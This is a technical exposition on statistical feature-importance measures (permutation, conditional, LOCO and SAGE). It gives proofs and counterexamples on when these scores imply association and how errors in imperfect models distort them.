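Suppose that $X_j$ is independent of $Y$ given the other features. The joint density of the data is then

$$p(x_j, x_{-j}, y) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j}, y)\,p(x_{-j}, y) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j})\,p(x_{-j}, y).$$

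The first step applies the definition of a conditional density. The second uses the conditional independence, since $y$ gives no further information about $x_j$ once $x_{-j}$ is known. The final expression is also the density of the data after the analyst redraws $X_j$ given the other features. The redrawn data have the same joint distribution as the original data, so any fixed function has the same expected loss on both. CFI is the difference between these two losses and is therefore zero.

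The argument requires nothing of the prediction function except that it is fixed, so the function could come from a misspecified class or a failed training run. By contraposition, a non-zero CFI implies that $X_j$ and $Y$ are associated given the other features, however bad the model is. A non-zero CFI also implies that the model uses $X_j$, because changing an input that a function ignores leaves its loss unchanged.

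The result holds even in an extreme case. Let $X_1$ and $Y$ be independent with mean zero and variance 1, and suppose that training produced the model $\hat f(x) = x_1$, which relies only on an uninformative feature. Its risk is the variance of $Y - X_1$, which is 2, twice the risk of always predicting zero. Redrawing $X_1$ replaces one uninformative value with another, so the risk stays at 2 and CFI is zero.

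This protection depends on redrawing $X_j$ from the correct distribution, which is usually unknown. A sampler that ignores the other features turns CFI into PFI, which lacks this protection. CFI therefore still requires a good model, but of $X_j$ rather than of $Y$.

König and colleagues prove the result for RFI in general, which explains the assumptions in the table. Redrawing $X_j$ given $G$ leaves the joint distribution unchanged if, given $G$, $X_j$ is jointly independent of $Y$ and the remaining features. A non-zero RFI therefore means that $X_j$ is associated with $Y$ given $G$, or with the remaining features given $G$ and $Y$. The assumption in the RFI row excludes the second possibility. CFI doesn't need this assumption because it conditions on all the other features, so none remain. PFI conditions on nothing, so any dependence between $X_j$ and the other features can make it non-zero.

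### Why LOCO and SAGE need optimal models

Ewald and colleagues use the model $\hat f(x) = x_1$ as a counterexample for SAGE too. Without any features, the averaged prediction is 0 and the risk is 1. With $X_1$, the prediction is $x_1$ and the risk is 2. The SAGE value function of $X_1$ is therefore $1 - 2 = -1$, although $X_1$ is independent of $Y$. If a learner returns $x_1$ when $X_1$ is available and zero when it isn't, LOCO is also $-1$.

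An analyst could recognise these scores as errors because they are negative. Zhao and Williamson note that population LOCO can never be negative, since adding features cannot worsen the best possible prediction. But a false score can also be positive, as in the earlier example of a restrictive class, where $Y = X_2 = X_1^2$. Given $X_1$, both $X_2$ and $Y$ are constants and therefore independent. The linear regression on both features is optimal but the one without $X_2$ is not, so LOCO is positive instead of zero. CFI is zero for the same full model, because redrawing $X_2$ given $X_1$ returns the same value.

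The optimality assumption for LOCO therefore applies to both the full and the reduced model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state the corresponding condition for large samples: under squared loss, LOCO reaches its population value if each model converges to its own optimum. When both models are optimal, LOCO is zero for a conditionally irrelevant feature. If $X_j$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond the other features, the conditional distribution of $Y$ given all features equals the one given $X_{-j}$, so the two optimal predictions and their risks are the same.

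LOCO and SAGE compare two different prediction functions, so anything that makes one function worse than the other affects the score, even if it is unrelated to the information in $X_j$. CFI avoids this problem when $X_j$ is irrelevant because it evaluates a single function on two sets of data that then have the same distribution.

### What a score of zero leaves open

A relevant feature can score zero because the model doesn't use it, as $X_2$ did in the straight-line regression in the first example. Loss-optimality rules this out only for features relevant to the aspect of $Y$ that the loss evaluates.

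Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome. They set the variance of $Y$ equal to a standard normal variable, but a variance can't be negative and that variable is negative half the time, so the version here squares it. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $Y$ be normal with mean $X_2$ and variance $X_1^2$. Then $X_1$ and $Y$ are associated. When $X_1$ is 0.1, $Y$ typically lies within 0.1 of $X_2$, and when $X_1$ is 2, it is often 2 or more away. The association remains if $X_2$ is unknown, because the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ alone is $1 + X_1^2$.

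Under squared loss, the optimal model is the conditional mean, $f^*(x) = x_2$. It doesn't depend on $X_1$, so PFI and CFI are zero. LOCO is zero because the optimal model without $X_1$ is the same function. SAGE is zero because adding $X_1$ doesn't improve the prediction of the mean, whether it is added before or after $X_2$. Inferring independence from these four zeros is therefore wrong, even though the model is optimal and there is no estimation error.

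Cross-entropy also applies to a continuous outcome if the model returns a density $q(y \mid x)$ instead of class probabilities. The optimal model is then the normal density with mean $x_2$ and variance $x_1^2$, which depends on $x_1$. Without $X_1$, the best density averages over all possible spreads, and the expected loss rises by the LOCO of $X_1$, about 0.42 with natural logarithms. CFI is infinite because, when a redrawn $X_1$ is close to zero, the model predicts that $Y$ is almost certainly very near $X_2$, and the penalty for an outcome elsewhere is so large that its average diverges. The rule that CFI is twice LOCO, which holds for squared loss, therefore fails here.

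The proof that zero CFI implies independence under cross-entropy uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra expected loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. For the optimal model,

$$\mathrm{CFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid X_j, X_{-j}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde X_j, X_{-j})\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the redrawn value. The divergence is never negative. Its average can only be zero if the original and the redrawn value almost always give the same distribution of $Y$, which means that $X_j$ is irrelevant once the other features are known. The corresponding formula under squared loss has the squared difference between two conditional means in place of the divergence. It is zero whenever the means agree, even if the distributions differ.

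Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that $Y = f^*(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of all the features. A feature can then affect $Y$ only by shifting its mean, so zero LOCO or CFI under squared loss does imply conditional independence. They treat this assumption as standard, and argue that a predictive model can't support scientific inference about any stronger notion of importance because it doesn't capture the other forms. This holds for a model that predicts the mean, but a model of the full distribution does capture them. In some applications the spread is the main interest, for example if a drug leaves average blood pressure unchanged but makes it more variable.

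For a binary outcome, the choice of loss matters less. The mean of a 0/1 variable is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. A feature that doesn't change the conditional mean therefore doesn't change the conditional distribution, so squared loss on predicted probabilities is sufficient for LOCO and CFI.

### Conditional SAGE and mutual information

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE and showed what it measures for a loss-optimal model. Under cross-entropy, the risk of the best prediction from a set of features $X_S$ is the conditional entropy of $Y$, the uncertainty that remains once $X_S$ is known. The reduction in risk compared with the best constant prediction is the mutual information $I(Y; X_S)$. One optimal model is enough to compute this mutual information for every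 subset, because averaging $P(Y \mid X)$ over the missing features, given the present ones, yields $P(Y \mid X_S)$.

Adding $X_j$ to the set lowers the risk by the conditional mutual information $I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$, and SAGE averages these gains:

$$\mathrm{SAGE}_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\; I(Y; X_j \mid X_S).$$

All the weights are positive and no term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, that is, if $X_j$ is independent of $Y$ given every subset of the other features. This proves the zero-score entry for conditional SAGE in the table. LOCO under cross-entropy is the unweighted term in which $S$ contains all the other features.

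A small example shows how the average mixes different associations. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin flip, $X_1$ is an exact copy of it, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy that is wrong 10% of the time. On its own, $X_2$ provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine $Y$. Once $X_1$ is available, $X_2$ adds no information. The SAGE value of $X_2$ is the average of these two contributions, about 0.27 bits, and $X_1$ receives the remaining 0.73.

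The other case is the earlier pair of coin flips, where $Y$ indicates whether they differ. Each flip provides no information about $Y$ on its own but one bit once the other is known, so each has a SAGE value of half a bit. A redundant feature and an indispensable one can therefore both have moderate SAGE values. LOCO would separate them, with zero for the noisy copy and one bit for each coin.

Under squared loss, the expected squared change in the conditional mean replaces the conditional mutual information. These terms can't be negative either, but, as with the variable spread, they can all be zero for a feature associated with $Y$.

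The link to information doesn't hold for the marginal version of SAGE. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the values then correspond less to the information in each feature and more to the mechanism of the model. Even an optimal model may not give optimal predictions for subsets of features, because averaging its predictions over feature values that don't occur together need not produce $P(Y \mid X_S)$.

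### Optimal models with different PFI scores

Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ all have mean zero and variance 1, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let $Y$ be independent of both. Ewald and colleagues consider the model

$$\hat f(x) = x_1 - x_2.$$

The terms cancel exactly here, whereas in König's example they almost cancelled and left a small excess risk. On unshuffled data, the model therefore always predicts zero, the conditional mean of $Y$, and is loss-optimal with a risk of 1. Shuffling $X_1$ changes the prediction error to $Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2$. These three variables are independent, so the risk is 3 and the PFI of $X_1$ is 2. PFI can therefore be substantial for a feature that has no association of any kind with $Y$, even when the model is loss-optimal.

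The model $c\,(x_1 - x_2)$ is also loss-optimal for any constant $c$, and its PFI is $2c^2$, so any non-negative number is the PFI of some loss-optimal model for this process. The marginal SAGE value function has the same problem. Averaging $x_2$ out of the model $x_1 - x_2$ independently of $x_1$ leaves the prediction $x_1$, whose risk is 2, so the value for $X_1$ is $-1$. LOCO, CFI and conditional SAGE are all zero for both features, because they only use predictions for feature combinations that occur.

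Risk depends only on the model's predictions on the support of the data, which here is the line $x_1 = x_2$, so optimality determines the model only on that line. Shuffling moves almost every row off it. Molnar and colleagues define population PFI by applying the formula to the true conditional mean, but they note that this mean doesn't exist where the density is zero. They give the example of a person who weighs 4 kg and is 2 m tall. The data-generating process doesn't determine an expected outcome for such a person, so population PFI may be undefined when features are strongly dependent.

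The fitted model's predictions outside the data depend on how the learner extends the function. Suppose that $Y$ is now $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is still a copy of $X_1$. Every model of the form $c\,x_1 + (1-c)\,x_2$ is optimal, with a PFI of $2c^2$ for $X_1$ and $2(1-c)^2$ for $X_2$. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients, gives identical columns the same coefficient. Apart from a little shrinkage, $c$ is one half and both features have a PFI of 0.5. A procedure that keeps only the first of any duplicate columns sets $c$ to 1, so the scores are 2 and 0. Analysts using these two methods would rank the features differently even though their models predict equally well, and more data would not remove the difference. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* likewise concludes that the exact biases of permutation methods depend on both the learning method and the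 dependence among the features.

### The support assumption

Population PFI is well defined if every region that has positive probability after shuffling makes $X_j$ independent of the other features also has positive probability in the original distribution. Optimality then also determines the predictions for the shuffled rows. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8 satisfy this condition because every combination of values is possible, though some are very rare. The PFI values given earlier for the correlated example are therefore properties of the data-generating process.

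Paillard and colleagues make a stronger assumption for their results on fitted models, namely that the features lie between 0 and 1 and that their joint density stays between two positive constants on the whole cube $[0,1]^p$. PFI and marginal SAGE require this assumption, while LOCO, CFI and conditional SAGE do not. Paillard and colleagues call it a strong assumption that limits how dependent the features can be.

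To see how the limit works, suppose two features are each uniform between 0 and 1, and their joint density is at least $a$ everywhere. We can then treat a fraction $a$ of the observations as spread evenly over the square, with no correlation, so the overall correlation is at most $1 - a$. With a correlation of 0.95, the density must fall to 0.05 or less somewhere. The density after shuffling is 1 everywhere, so in some places shuffled rows are at least twenty times as common as real ones. The assumption still holds formally, but the analyst is using predictions from regions where the model was trained on few cases.

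Many data sets violate even the weaker condition. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* mentions permuted data sets that contain retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The bicycle data violate it too, because they include both the month and the season. So does any data set that contains a total along with its parts, or that encodes a category as several yes-or-no columns.

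Assuming only that no feature is an exact function of the others, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues do, excludes the exact copy but isn't sufficient. Let $X_2$ equal $X_1$ plus noise that is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and let $Y$ be independent of both. Neither feature determines the other, but they never differ by more than 1. A model that predicts zero whenever $|x_1 - x_2| \le 1$, and something else otherwise, is loss-optimal and has a positive PFI for both features. A neural network built from piecewise linear functions can represent such a model exactly.

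Reyero Lobo and colleagues also argue that training filters out irrelevant features. Under a strictly convex loss such as squared loss, a model whose predictions vary with a conditionally irrelevant feature has a higher risk than the same model with that feature averaged out. A learner that approaches the lowest risk should therefore stop relying on the feature. The argument is sound where there are data. But the model $x_1 - x_2$ is constant on the line where its data lie, so averaging doesn't lower its risk, and minimizing the risk doesn't require removing the two terms.

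An analyst can check for extrapolation before trusting a PFI score. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a test that measures how far the shuffled rows extrapolate and compares this with the same measurement for a shuffled baseline feature. If shuffling a feature causes no extrapolation, the two measurements should be equal on average. The test obtains a p-value by repeatedly swapping the labels of the paired measurements at random. A small p-value is a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't give the correct score.

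The alternative is to avoid evaluating the model on rows unlike its training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* restricts the permutations by mapping each feature to a normal distribution and back. If the features depend on each other in the way that jointly normal variables do, the new rows have the same distribution as the original data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* instead shuffles the feature and trains a new model on the shuffled data, so the training data include the kinds of combinations used in evaluation. Since the shuffled column is useless, the best new model ignores it, and the score approaches LOCO. Both methods have a clear interpretation because they measure something other than ordinary PFI.

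### PFI without marginal association

Even with full support and an optimal model, PFI can be nonzero for a feature that has no marginal association with $Y$. In the earlier example of two independent coin flips, $Y = 1$ if the flips differ and $Y = 0$ otherwise, so $X_1$ alone is independent of $Y$. All four combinations occur, so shuffling creates no impossible rows. The optimal model predicts $Y$ without error. Shuffling $X_1$ makes its prediction wrong half the time, so PFI is 0.5 under squared loss. Under cross-entropy, PFI is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to outcomes that occur.

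The features in this example are independent overall but not given $Y$, because the coins always agree when $Y = 0$ and always differ when $Y = 1$. The table therefore requires independence given $Y$ before a non-zero PFI implies marginal association. This requirement is plausible for symptoms that a disease produces separately. It usually fails when several features jointly determine the outcome, even if they are independent of each other. In the first example, where $Y = X_1 + X_2^2 + \varepsilon$, a case with a given $Y$ and a large $X_1$ probably has a small $X_2^2$.

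To interpret a zero PFI, the table requires independence both overall and given $Y$. For an outcome with two values, this pair of conditions is so strong that it leaves little to infer. Let $\pi$ be the probability that $Y = 1$, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the densities of the features given $Y = 1$ and $Y = 0$. If $X_j$ is independent of the other features given $Y$, then

$$p(x_j, x_{-j}) - p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j}) = \pi(1-\pi)\,[p_1(x_j) - p_0(x_j)]\,[p_1(x_{-j}) - p_0(x_{-j})].$$

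Overall independence makes the left side zero for all values, so one of the brackets is always zero. Either $X_j$ is unrelated to $Y$, or the other features together are unrelated to $Y$. An analyst who knew that the conditions held for a feature marginally associated with $Y$ would therefore also know that the other features were useless for predicting $Y$.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that PFI belongs with the conditional measures. For an optimal model under squared loss, with the support condition in place,

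$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^*(X) - f^*(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2\bigr].$$

This is zero exactly when the optimal prediction doesn't depend on $X_j$, which is also when LOCO and CFI are zero. The coins have a positive PFI because each is informative given the other. Conversely, if $X_1$ is correlated with $X_2$ and $Y$ depends only on $X_2$, then $X_1$ has a marginal association with $Y$ but a PFI of zero.

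The two positions are compatible because they start from different assumptions. To interpret a non-zero PFI, Ewald and colleagues allow any model but restrict the features. Their restriction makes conditional association imply marginal association. If $X_j$ is independent of the other features given $Y$, and also independent of $Y$, then it is independent of $Y$ and the other features jointly, so it can't be informative in combination either. Reyero Lobo and colleagues allow dependent features but require an optimal model. At the optimum, their interpretation covers more cases and explains both the coins and the correlated proxy. But it concerns only whether PFI is zero. In the correlated version of the first example, PFI and CFI both indicate that the two features matter, but they give different values for how much.

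## Proofs for imperfect models

Most of the inferences in the previous section require optimal models, so a researcher needs to know how wrong a score can be when the models are not optimal. For LOCO under squared loss, this error can be derived exactly.

### The error in a fitted LOCO score

Let $\hat f$ be the fitted model with all features and $\hat f_{-j}$ the fitted model without $X_j$, and let $f^*$ and $f^*_{-j}$ be the corresponding optima. Each fitted model's excess risk is its mean squared distance from its optimum, so subtracting population LOCO from fitted LOCO leaves only the two distances:

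$$\bigl[R(\hat f_{-j}) - R(\hat f)\bigr] - \bigl[R(f^*_{-j}) - R(f^*)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f_{-j} - f^*_{-j})^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f - f^*)^2\bigr].$$

Zhao and Williamson state this identity and stress that it has no remainder term. The identity holds for any two fixed functions, whether their errors come from a misspecified model class, a small sample or poor training.

Errors in the full model lower the LOCO score, and errors in the reduced model raise it. The full model's excess risk can't be larger than its total risk, which limits how far LOCO can understate importance. The bicycle forest leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, so apart from sampling error, its LOCO scores are too low by at most 10% of the variance. There is no similar limit on how far LOCO can overstate importance, because a bad enough reduced model makes any feature look important.

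### A hidden feature and an invented one

In the first example, $Y = X_1 + X_2^2 + \varepsilon$, and the best linear fit, $x_1 + 1$, does not use $X_2$. The linear LOCO of $X_2$ is therefore 0 instead of 2, even though $X_2$ is relevant. The reduced model is optimal, so this error comes entirely from the full model's excess risk of 2.

A second process leads to the opposite mistake. Let $X_1$ be standard normal, and let

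$$Y = X_1^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = X_1^2 + U,$$

where $U$ is independent of $X_1$ and $\varepsilon$, with mean 0 and variance 2. $X_2$ is a noisy measurement of $X_1^2$. Anyone who knows $X_1$ can compute $X_1^2$ exactly, so $X_2$ adds nothing and its population LOCO is 0.

A linear regression can't represent $X_1^2$, and $X_1$ is uncorrelated with $X_1^2$, so the best coefficient on $X_1$ is zero and the regression relies on $X_2$. The covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ is 2 and the variance of $X_2$ is 4, which gives a slope of one half and the best linear fit $(1 + x_2)/2$. Its risk is $1 + \sigma^2$. Without $X_2$, the best linear fit is the constant 1, with a risk of $2 + \sigma^2$, so the linear LOCO of $X_2$ is 1. The linear LOCO of $X_1$ is 0, although the optimal prediction depends on $X_1$ alone. The regression ranks the two features in the wrong order, and more data would only make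 the analyst more confident in that ranking.

CFI does not produce this error for $X_2$. Redrawing $X_2$ given $X_1$ keeps $X_1^2$ and replaces $U$ with a fresh draw from the same distribution. The prediction error of the linear fit is $(X_1^2 - 1)/2 - U/2 + \varepsilon$, and its variance is the same with the new $U$, so CFI is 0. But CFI is also 0 for $X_1$, because the linear fit does not use $X_1$.

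| Best linear fit | Excess risk, full model | Excess risk, reduced model | Linear LOCO | Population LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First process, $X_1$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First process, $X_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second process, $X_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, LOCO is exactly right even though both models are far from optimal, because both miss the same term, $X_2^2$, and their errors cancel. LOCO's accuracy depends on the difference between the two models' excess risks, so a large excess risk doesn't always distort the score.

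### Why errors near the optimum matter less

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) defines population importance as the difference between the best achievable performance with all the features and without those of interest. Performance can mean $R^2$, cross-entropy, classification accuracy or the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one. With squared loss, the definition gives population LOCO. The analyst estimates importance by fitting one model with the features of interest and one without them, then comparing their performance.

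To see when this works, let $R_n$ be the average loss on $n$ test cases. The error in estimating the lowest possible risk has three parts:

$$R_n(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \bigl[R_n(f^*) - R(f^*)\bigr] + \bigl[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\bigr] + r_n.$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and would remain even if the analyst knew $f^*$. The second is the excess risk. The remainder $r_n$ comes from how the model's error interacts with the particular test cases.

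The second bracket can be negligible even though a flexible model usually approaches the optimum more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. Because $f^*$ minimizes the risk, the risk has zero slope there, and a small error in the model has only a second-order effect. In the first process, a model with a coefficient of 1.1 instead of 1 on $x_1$ has an excess risk of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and one with a coefficient of 1.01 has an excess risk of 0.0001. If the typical distance between the model and the optimum shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and the excess risk becomes negligible beside the sampling error.

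When analysts plug a flexible model into a formula for some other quantity, the model's bias typically affects the result at first order, and they have to add a correction. Williamson and colleagues prove that a large class of importance measures needs no correction. Their exceptions include the importance of a patient characteristic for choosing treatments. The performance of a treatment rule is the average outcome if everyone followed it, and estimating that average requires a separate model of how the outcome depends on treatment. The rule optimizes this average but the outcome model does not, so the outcome model's error affects the estimate at first order.

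The quadratic relation is exact for squared loss. Classification accuracy needs an extra condition, because a tiny error can change the predicted class of a case whose true probability is near one half. The share of cases with a true probability within $t$ of one half must be at most proportional to $t$.

If the conditions hold for both models and the importance is positive, the estimate is approximately normal and a standard 95% interval is valid. Suppose the noise in the first process is normal with variance 1, and the analyst has optimal models and 10,000 test cases. The LOCO of $X_2$ is 2, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.08. If the models were imperfect, a difference of 0.01 between their excess risks would hardly affect the interval, but a difference of 0.4 would put the true value far outside it.

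### What cross-fitting removes

If the analyst evaluates a model on its own training data, the remainder $r_n$ can be large because the model has adapted to the noise in those cases. Restricting the complexity of the fitted functions is one solution, but flexible learners often violate such restrictions. Cross-fitting makes the restrictions unnecessary. Given the training data, the model is a fixed function, and the evaluation cases are independent of it. The remainder then has mean zero, and its variance is at most the mean squared difference between the losses of $\hat f$ and $f^*$, divided by $n$. The remainder becomes negligible if this mean squared difference approaches zero, however complex the learner is.

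Cross-fitting doesn't affect the excess risk, so the model error must still shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The regressions in the two linear examples would not meet this requirement with any amount of cross-fitting.

Zhao and Williamson extend the theory to a form of LOCO that needs less computation because it trains many small models on random subsets of the cases and features. The full prediction averages all the small models, and the reduced prediction averages only those trained without $X_j$, so no model has to be retrained. They prove that if both averages approach their optima faster than $n^{-1/4}$, fitted and population importance differ by much less than the sampling error. In their simulations, too, the agreement is closest when the learner suits the process. The rate condition is hard to meet if each small model is trained on a fixed share of the features. With a share of 80%,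 the average contains only 80% of the effect of $X_1$ and of $X_2^2$ in the first process, even with unlimited data, which leaves an excess risk of 0.12.

### How fast flexible learners improve

Paillard and colleagues object that modern learners are unlikely to reach the required rate of $n^{-1/4}$. They cite results that the error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ when there are $d$ features, and that random forests behave similarly. Ignoring constants, at $n = 10{,}000$ the required rate gives an error of 0.1, while $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ with 20 features gives about 0.66. Squaring these errors gives an excess risk of 0.01 at the required rate, which is the same size as the sampling error, and 0.43 at the slower rate. The analyst would need $10^{22}$ observations to bring the error down from 0.66 to 0.1.

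Paillard and colleagues therefore keep the excess risk in the result. For LOCO they prove that

$$\text{estimated LOCO} - \text{population LOCO} = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ are the excess risks of the full and the reduced model, and the last term is an error that shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. For squared loss, this is the identity above plus sampling error. They assume that each model's losses approach those of its optimum, but the proof needs less: if the losses have bounded variance, the remainder is already of order $n^{-1/2}$. The result therefore also covers misspecified models, whose excess risk never disappears.

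The two excess risks could partly cancel, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the errors generally don't, because each training run ends at a different solution and models with different numbers of features have different error distributions. The constants need not be equal either. If they were, the same rates would give 0.433 for a full model with 20 features and 0.416 for a reduced model with 19, a difference of only 0.017.

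The slow rate applies to a worst case in which the optimal prediction is continuous but has no other helpful structure. By a standard result in nonparametric statistics, if the optimum has $s$ derivatives, the best possible rate is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ when $s$ exceeds $d/2$. With 20 features, this requires more than ten derivatives. Other kinds of structure help more. If the optimum is a sum of smooth functions of single features, as in the first process, a learner that exploits this can achieve the rate for one feature. With one derivative, that rate is $n^{-1/3}$, or about 0.05 at $n = 10{,}000$. It also helps if the optimum depends on only a few of the features. Paillard and colleagues accept that such structure may help but doubt that it is usually enough.

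*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence rate for neural networks whose exponent does not depend on the number of features. The method trains one network with all the features. For the reduced model, it replaces the feature being assessed with its mean and adjusts the weights using a linear approximation around their fitted values. This "lazy" adjustment takes much less computation than retraining. The error of the full network is at most of order $\sqrt{W \log n / n}$, where $W$ is the number of weights. It shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ if $W$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}/\log n$.

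Two assumptions matter most. The network must be able to represent the true log-odds exactly, so that there is no approximation error, and it must be small. At $n = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ is about 11, which is enough weights for a single hidden unit with ten inputs. The networks in Singh and colleagues' simulations have ten inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 3,050 weights. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ reaches 3,050 only when there are more than four billion observations.

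The reduced model also requires the assumption that the eigenvalues of a certain matrix fall quickly, so that a few directions account for most of the variation. This matrix measures how similarly different cases respond to a change in the weights. Earlier work proves the assumption for networks before training. Singh and colleagues have no proof for trained networks and check it by simulation. They argue that it is plausible because the weights of very large networks move little during training, but this argument applies to networks with far more weights than their rate allows.

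The theorem makes fast rates credible for a process that a small network describes exactly. To use it, a researcher needs a subject-matter reason to expect such a process. High test accuracy isn't enough, because even a tiny excess risk can be larger than a feature's importance, as in Vowels's simulation.

### Testing for zero importance

Even with fast rates, the standard interval fails when the population importance is exactly zero. Let $d(X) = f^*(X) - f^*_{-j}(X_{-j})$ be the feature's contribution to the optimal prediction. For optimal models under squared loss, removing the feature changes the loss in each case by

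$$(\varepsilon + d)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 2\varepsilon d + d^2.$$

If the feature is irrelevant, $d$ is always zero, and so is the change in every case. The sampling error that normally dominates the estimate disappears, leaving only the second-order errors of the two models, which needn't follow a normal distribution. The estimated standard error also shrinks towards zero, so the outcome of a test depends on whether it shrinks faster than the second-order errors. According to Williamson and colleagues, the test may fail to control the false positive rate, or the rate may tend to zero, depending on the learners.

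This problem affects the lazy-training method too. Singh and colleagues derive their test from a normal distribution whose variance is zero when the feature is irrelevant. Their algorithm also evaluates both models on the same test cases. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the test's false positive rate.

Williamson and colleagues fix the test by splitting the sample, estimating the full model's risk on one half and the reduced model's risk on the other. The sampling errors of the two estimates don't cancel when the importance is zero, so the difference between the estimates is approximately normal. The analyst can also test whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold, since a large enough sample would make even a trivial importance statistically significant.

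Splitting the test cases makes the estimate much less precise because it gives up the case-by-case comparison, which had removed most of the noise. Suppose a feature has a LOCO of 0.01, its contribution $d$ is normal, and the noise is normal with variance 1. With 10,000 test cases and optimal models, the standard error is 0.002 without splitting and 0.028 with it. The importance is five standard errors from zero without splitting and about a third of a standard error from zero with it. With splitting, a one-sided 5% test would need about 500,000 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this feature.

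Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, also describe the loss of power as considerable, and they add a problem with testing many features. If the analyst uses the same split for every feature, the scores of the irrelevant features share nearly the same sampling error. This makes the scores almost identical, so false positives tend to occur together. Wen and colleagues draw a new split for each feature, which makes the errors nearly independent. The scores of irrelevant features are then roughly symmetric around zero, so the number of scores below $-t$ estimates the number of false positives above $t$. The analyst chooses $t$ to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a set level.

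To save computation, they set the feature to a constant, such as zero, and record the rise in the full model's risk instead of training reduced models. Like shuffling, this can create cases that never occur. In the earlier example, where $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ and $Y$ is unrelated to both, this method gives $X_1$ a score of 1 for the optimal model $x_1 - x_2$.

Other researchers keep all the data together and widen the interval by a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This prevents the standard error from vanishing too quickly but makes weak features harder to detect.

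### Conditional SAGE errs in one direction

Paillard and colleagues extend their LOCO result to SAGE. For a set $S$ of features, let $\mathcal{E}_S$ be the excess risk of the fitted model over the optimal model after averaging the features outside $S$ out of both. Apart from sampling error, the error in the SAGE value of $X_j$ is the weighted average of $\mathcal{E}_S - \mathcal{E}_{S \cup \{j\}}$ over all sets $S$ of the other features. The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would contradict its own result for LOCO.

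Under squared loss, conditional SAGE can understate population importance but never overstate it, provided the analyst computes the conditional averages exactly. Let $\delta = \hat f - f^*$ be the model's error. Averaging $\delta$ over the features outside $S$ leaves an error with mean square $\mathcal{E}_S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid X_S]^2\bigr]$. Averaging over more features can only reduce a mean square, so $\mathcal{E}_S$ is never larger than $\mathcal{E}_{S \cup \{j\}}$, and adding feature $j$ to $S$ reduces the loss by no more than it would for $f^*$. The total shortfall over all features is the variance of $\delta$.

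In the first process, the linear fit has SAGE values of 1 and 0, while the population values are 1 and 2. The shortfall of 2 equals the excess risk. In the second process, the linear fit gives $X_2$ a value of 0.25, but the population value is at least 0.5 because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ well when $X_1$ is unavailable.

A positive conditional SAGE value under squared loss therefore implies that the feature is associated with $Y$ given some set of other features, even if the model is bad. The rule in the earlier table requires an optimal model because it covers all non-zero values, and a bad model can give an irrelevant feature a negative value. With LOCO or marginal SAGE, a positive value from a bad model does not guarantee such an association. In the second process, for example, marginal SAGE gives $X_2$ a value of 1, although the value is 0 for the optimal model.

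### CFI and PFI depend on the model to first order

CFI uses the same model for both predictions. Under squared loss, we can expand the two squares and subtract. The terms in $Y^2$ cancel, and so do those in $\hat f^2$, because the redrawn features have the same distribution as the original ones. Only the products of $Y$ and the predictions remain, and they give

$$\mathrm{CFI}_j(\hat f) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f^*(X), \hat f(X) \mid X_{-j}\bigr)\bigr].$$

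At the optimum, the covariance is a variance, and CFI is twice LOCO, as before. For an irrelevant feature, $f^*$ is constant given $X_{-j}$, so CFI is zero for any $\hat f$. For a relevant feature, if $\hat f = f^* + \delta$, CFI differs from its value at the optimum by an amount proportional to $\delta$, not $\delta^2$. Paillard and colleagues also find that the error in CFI is linear in the model error, because the excess risks cancel.

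Suppose the fitted model in the first process is $0.9\,x_1 + x_2^2$. Half the CFI of $X_1$ is 0.9, an error of 10%. If the reduced model is optimal, LOCO is 0.99, an error of 1%. LOCO is more accurate here because the feature is important and the models are good.

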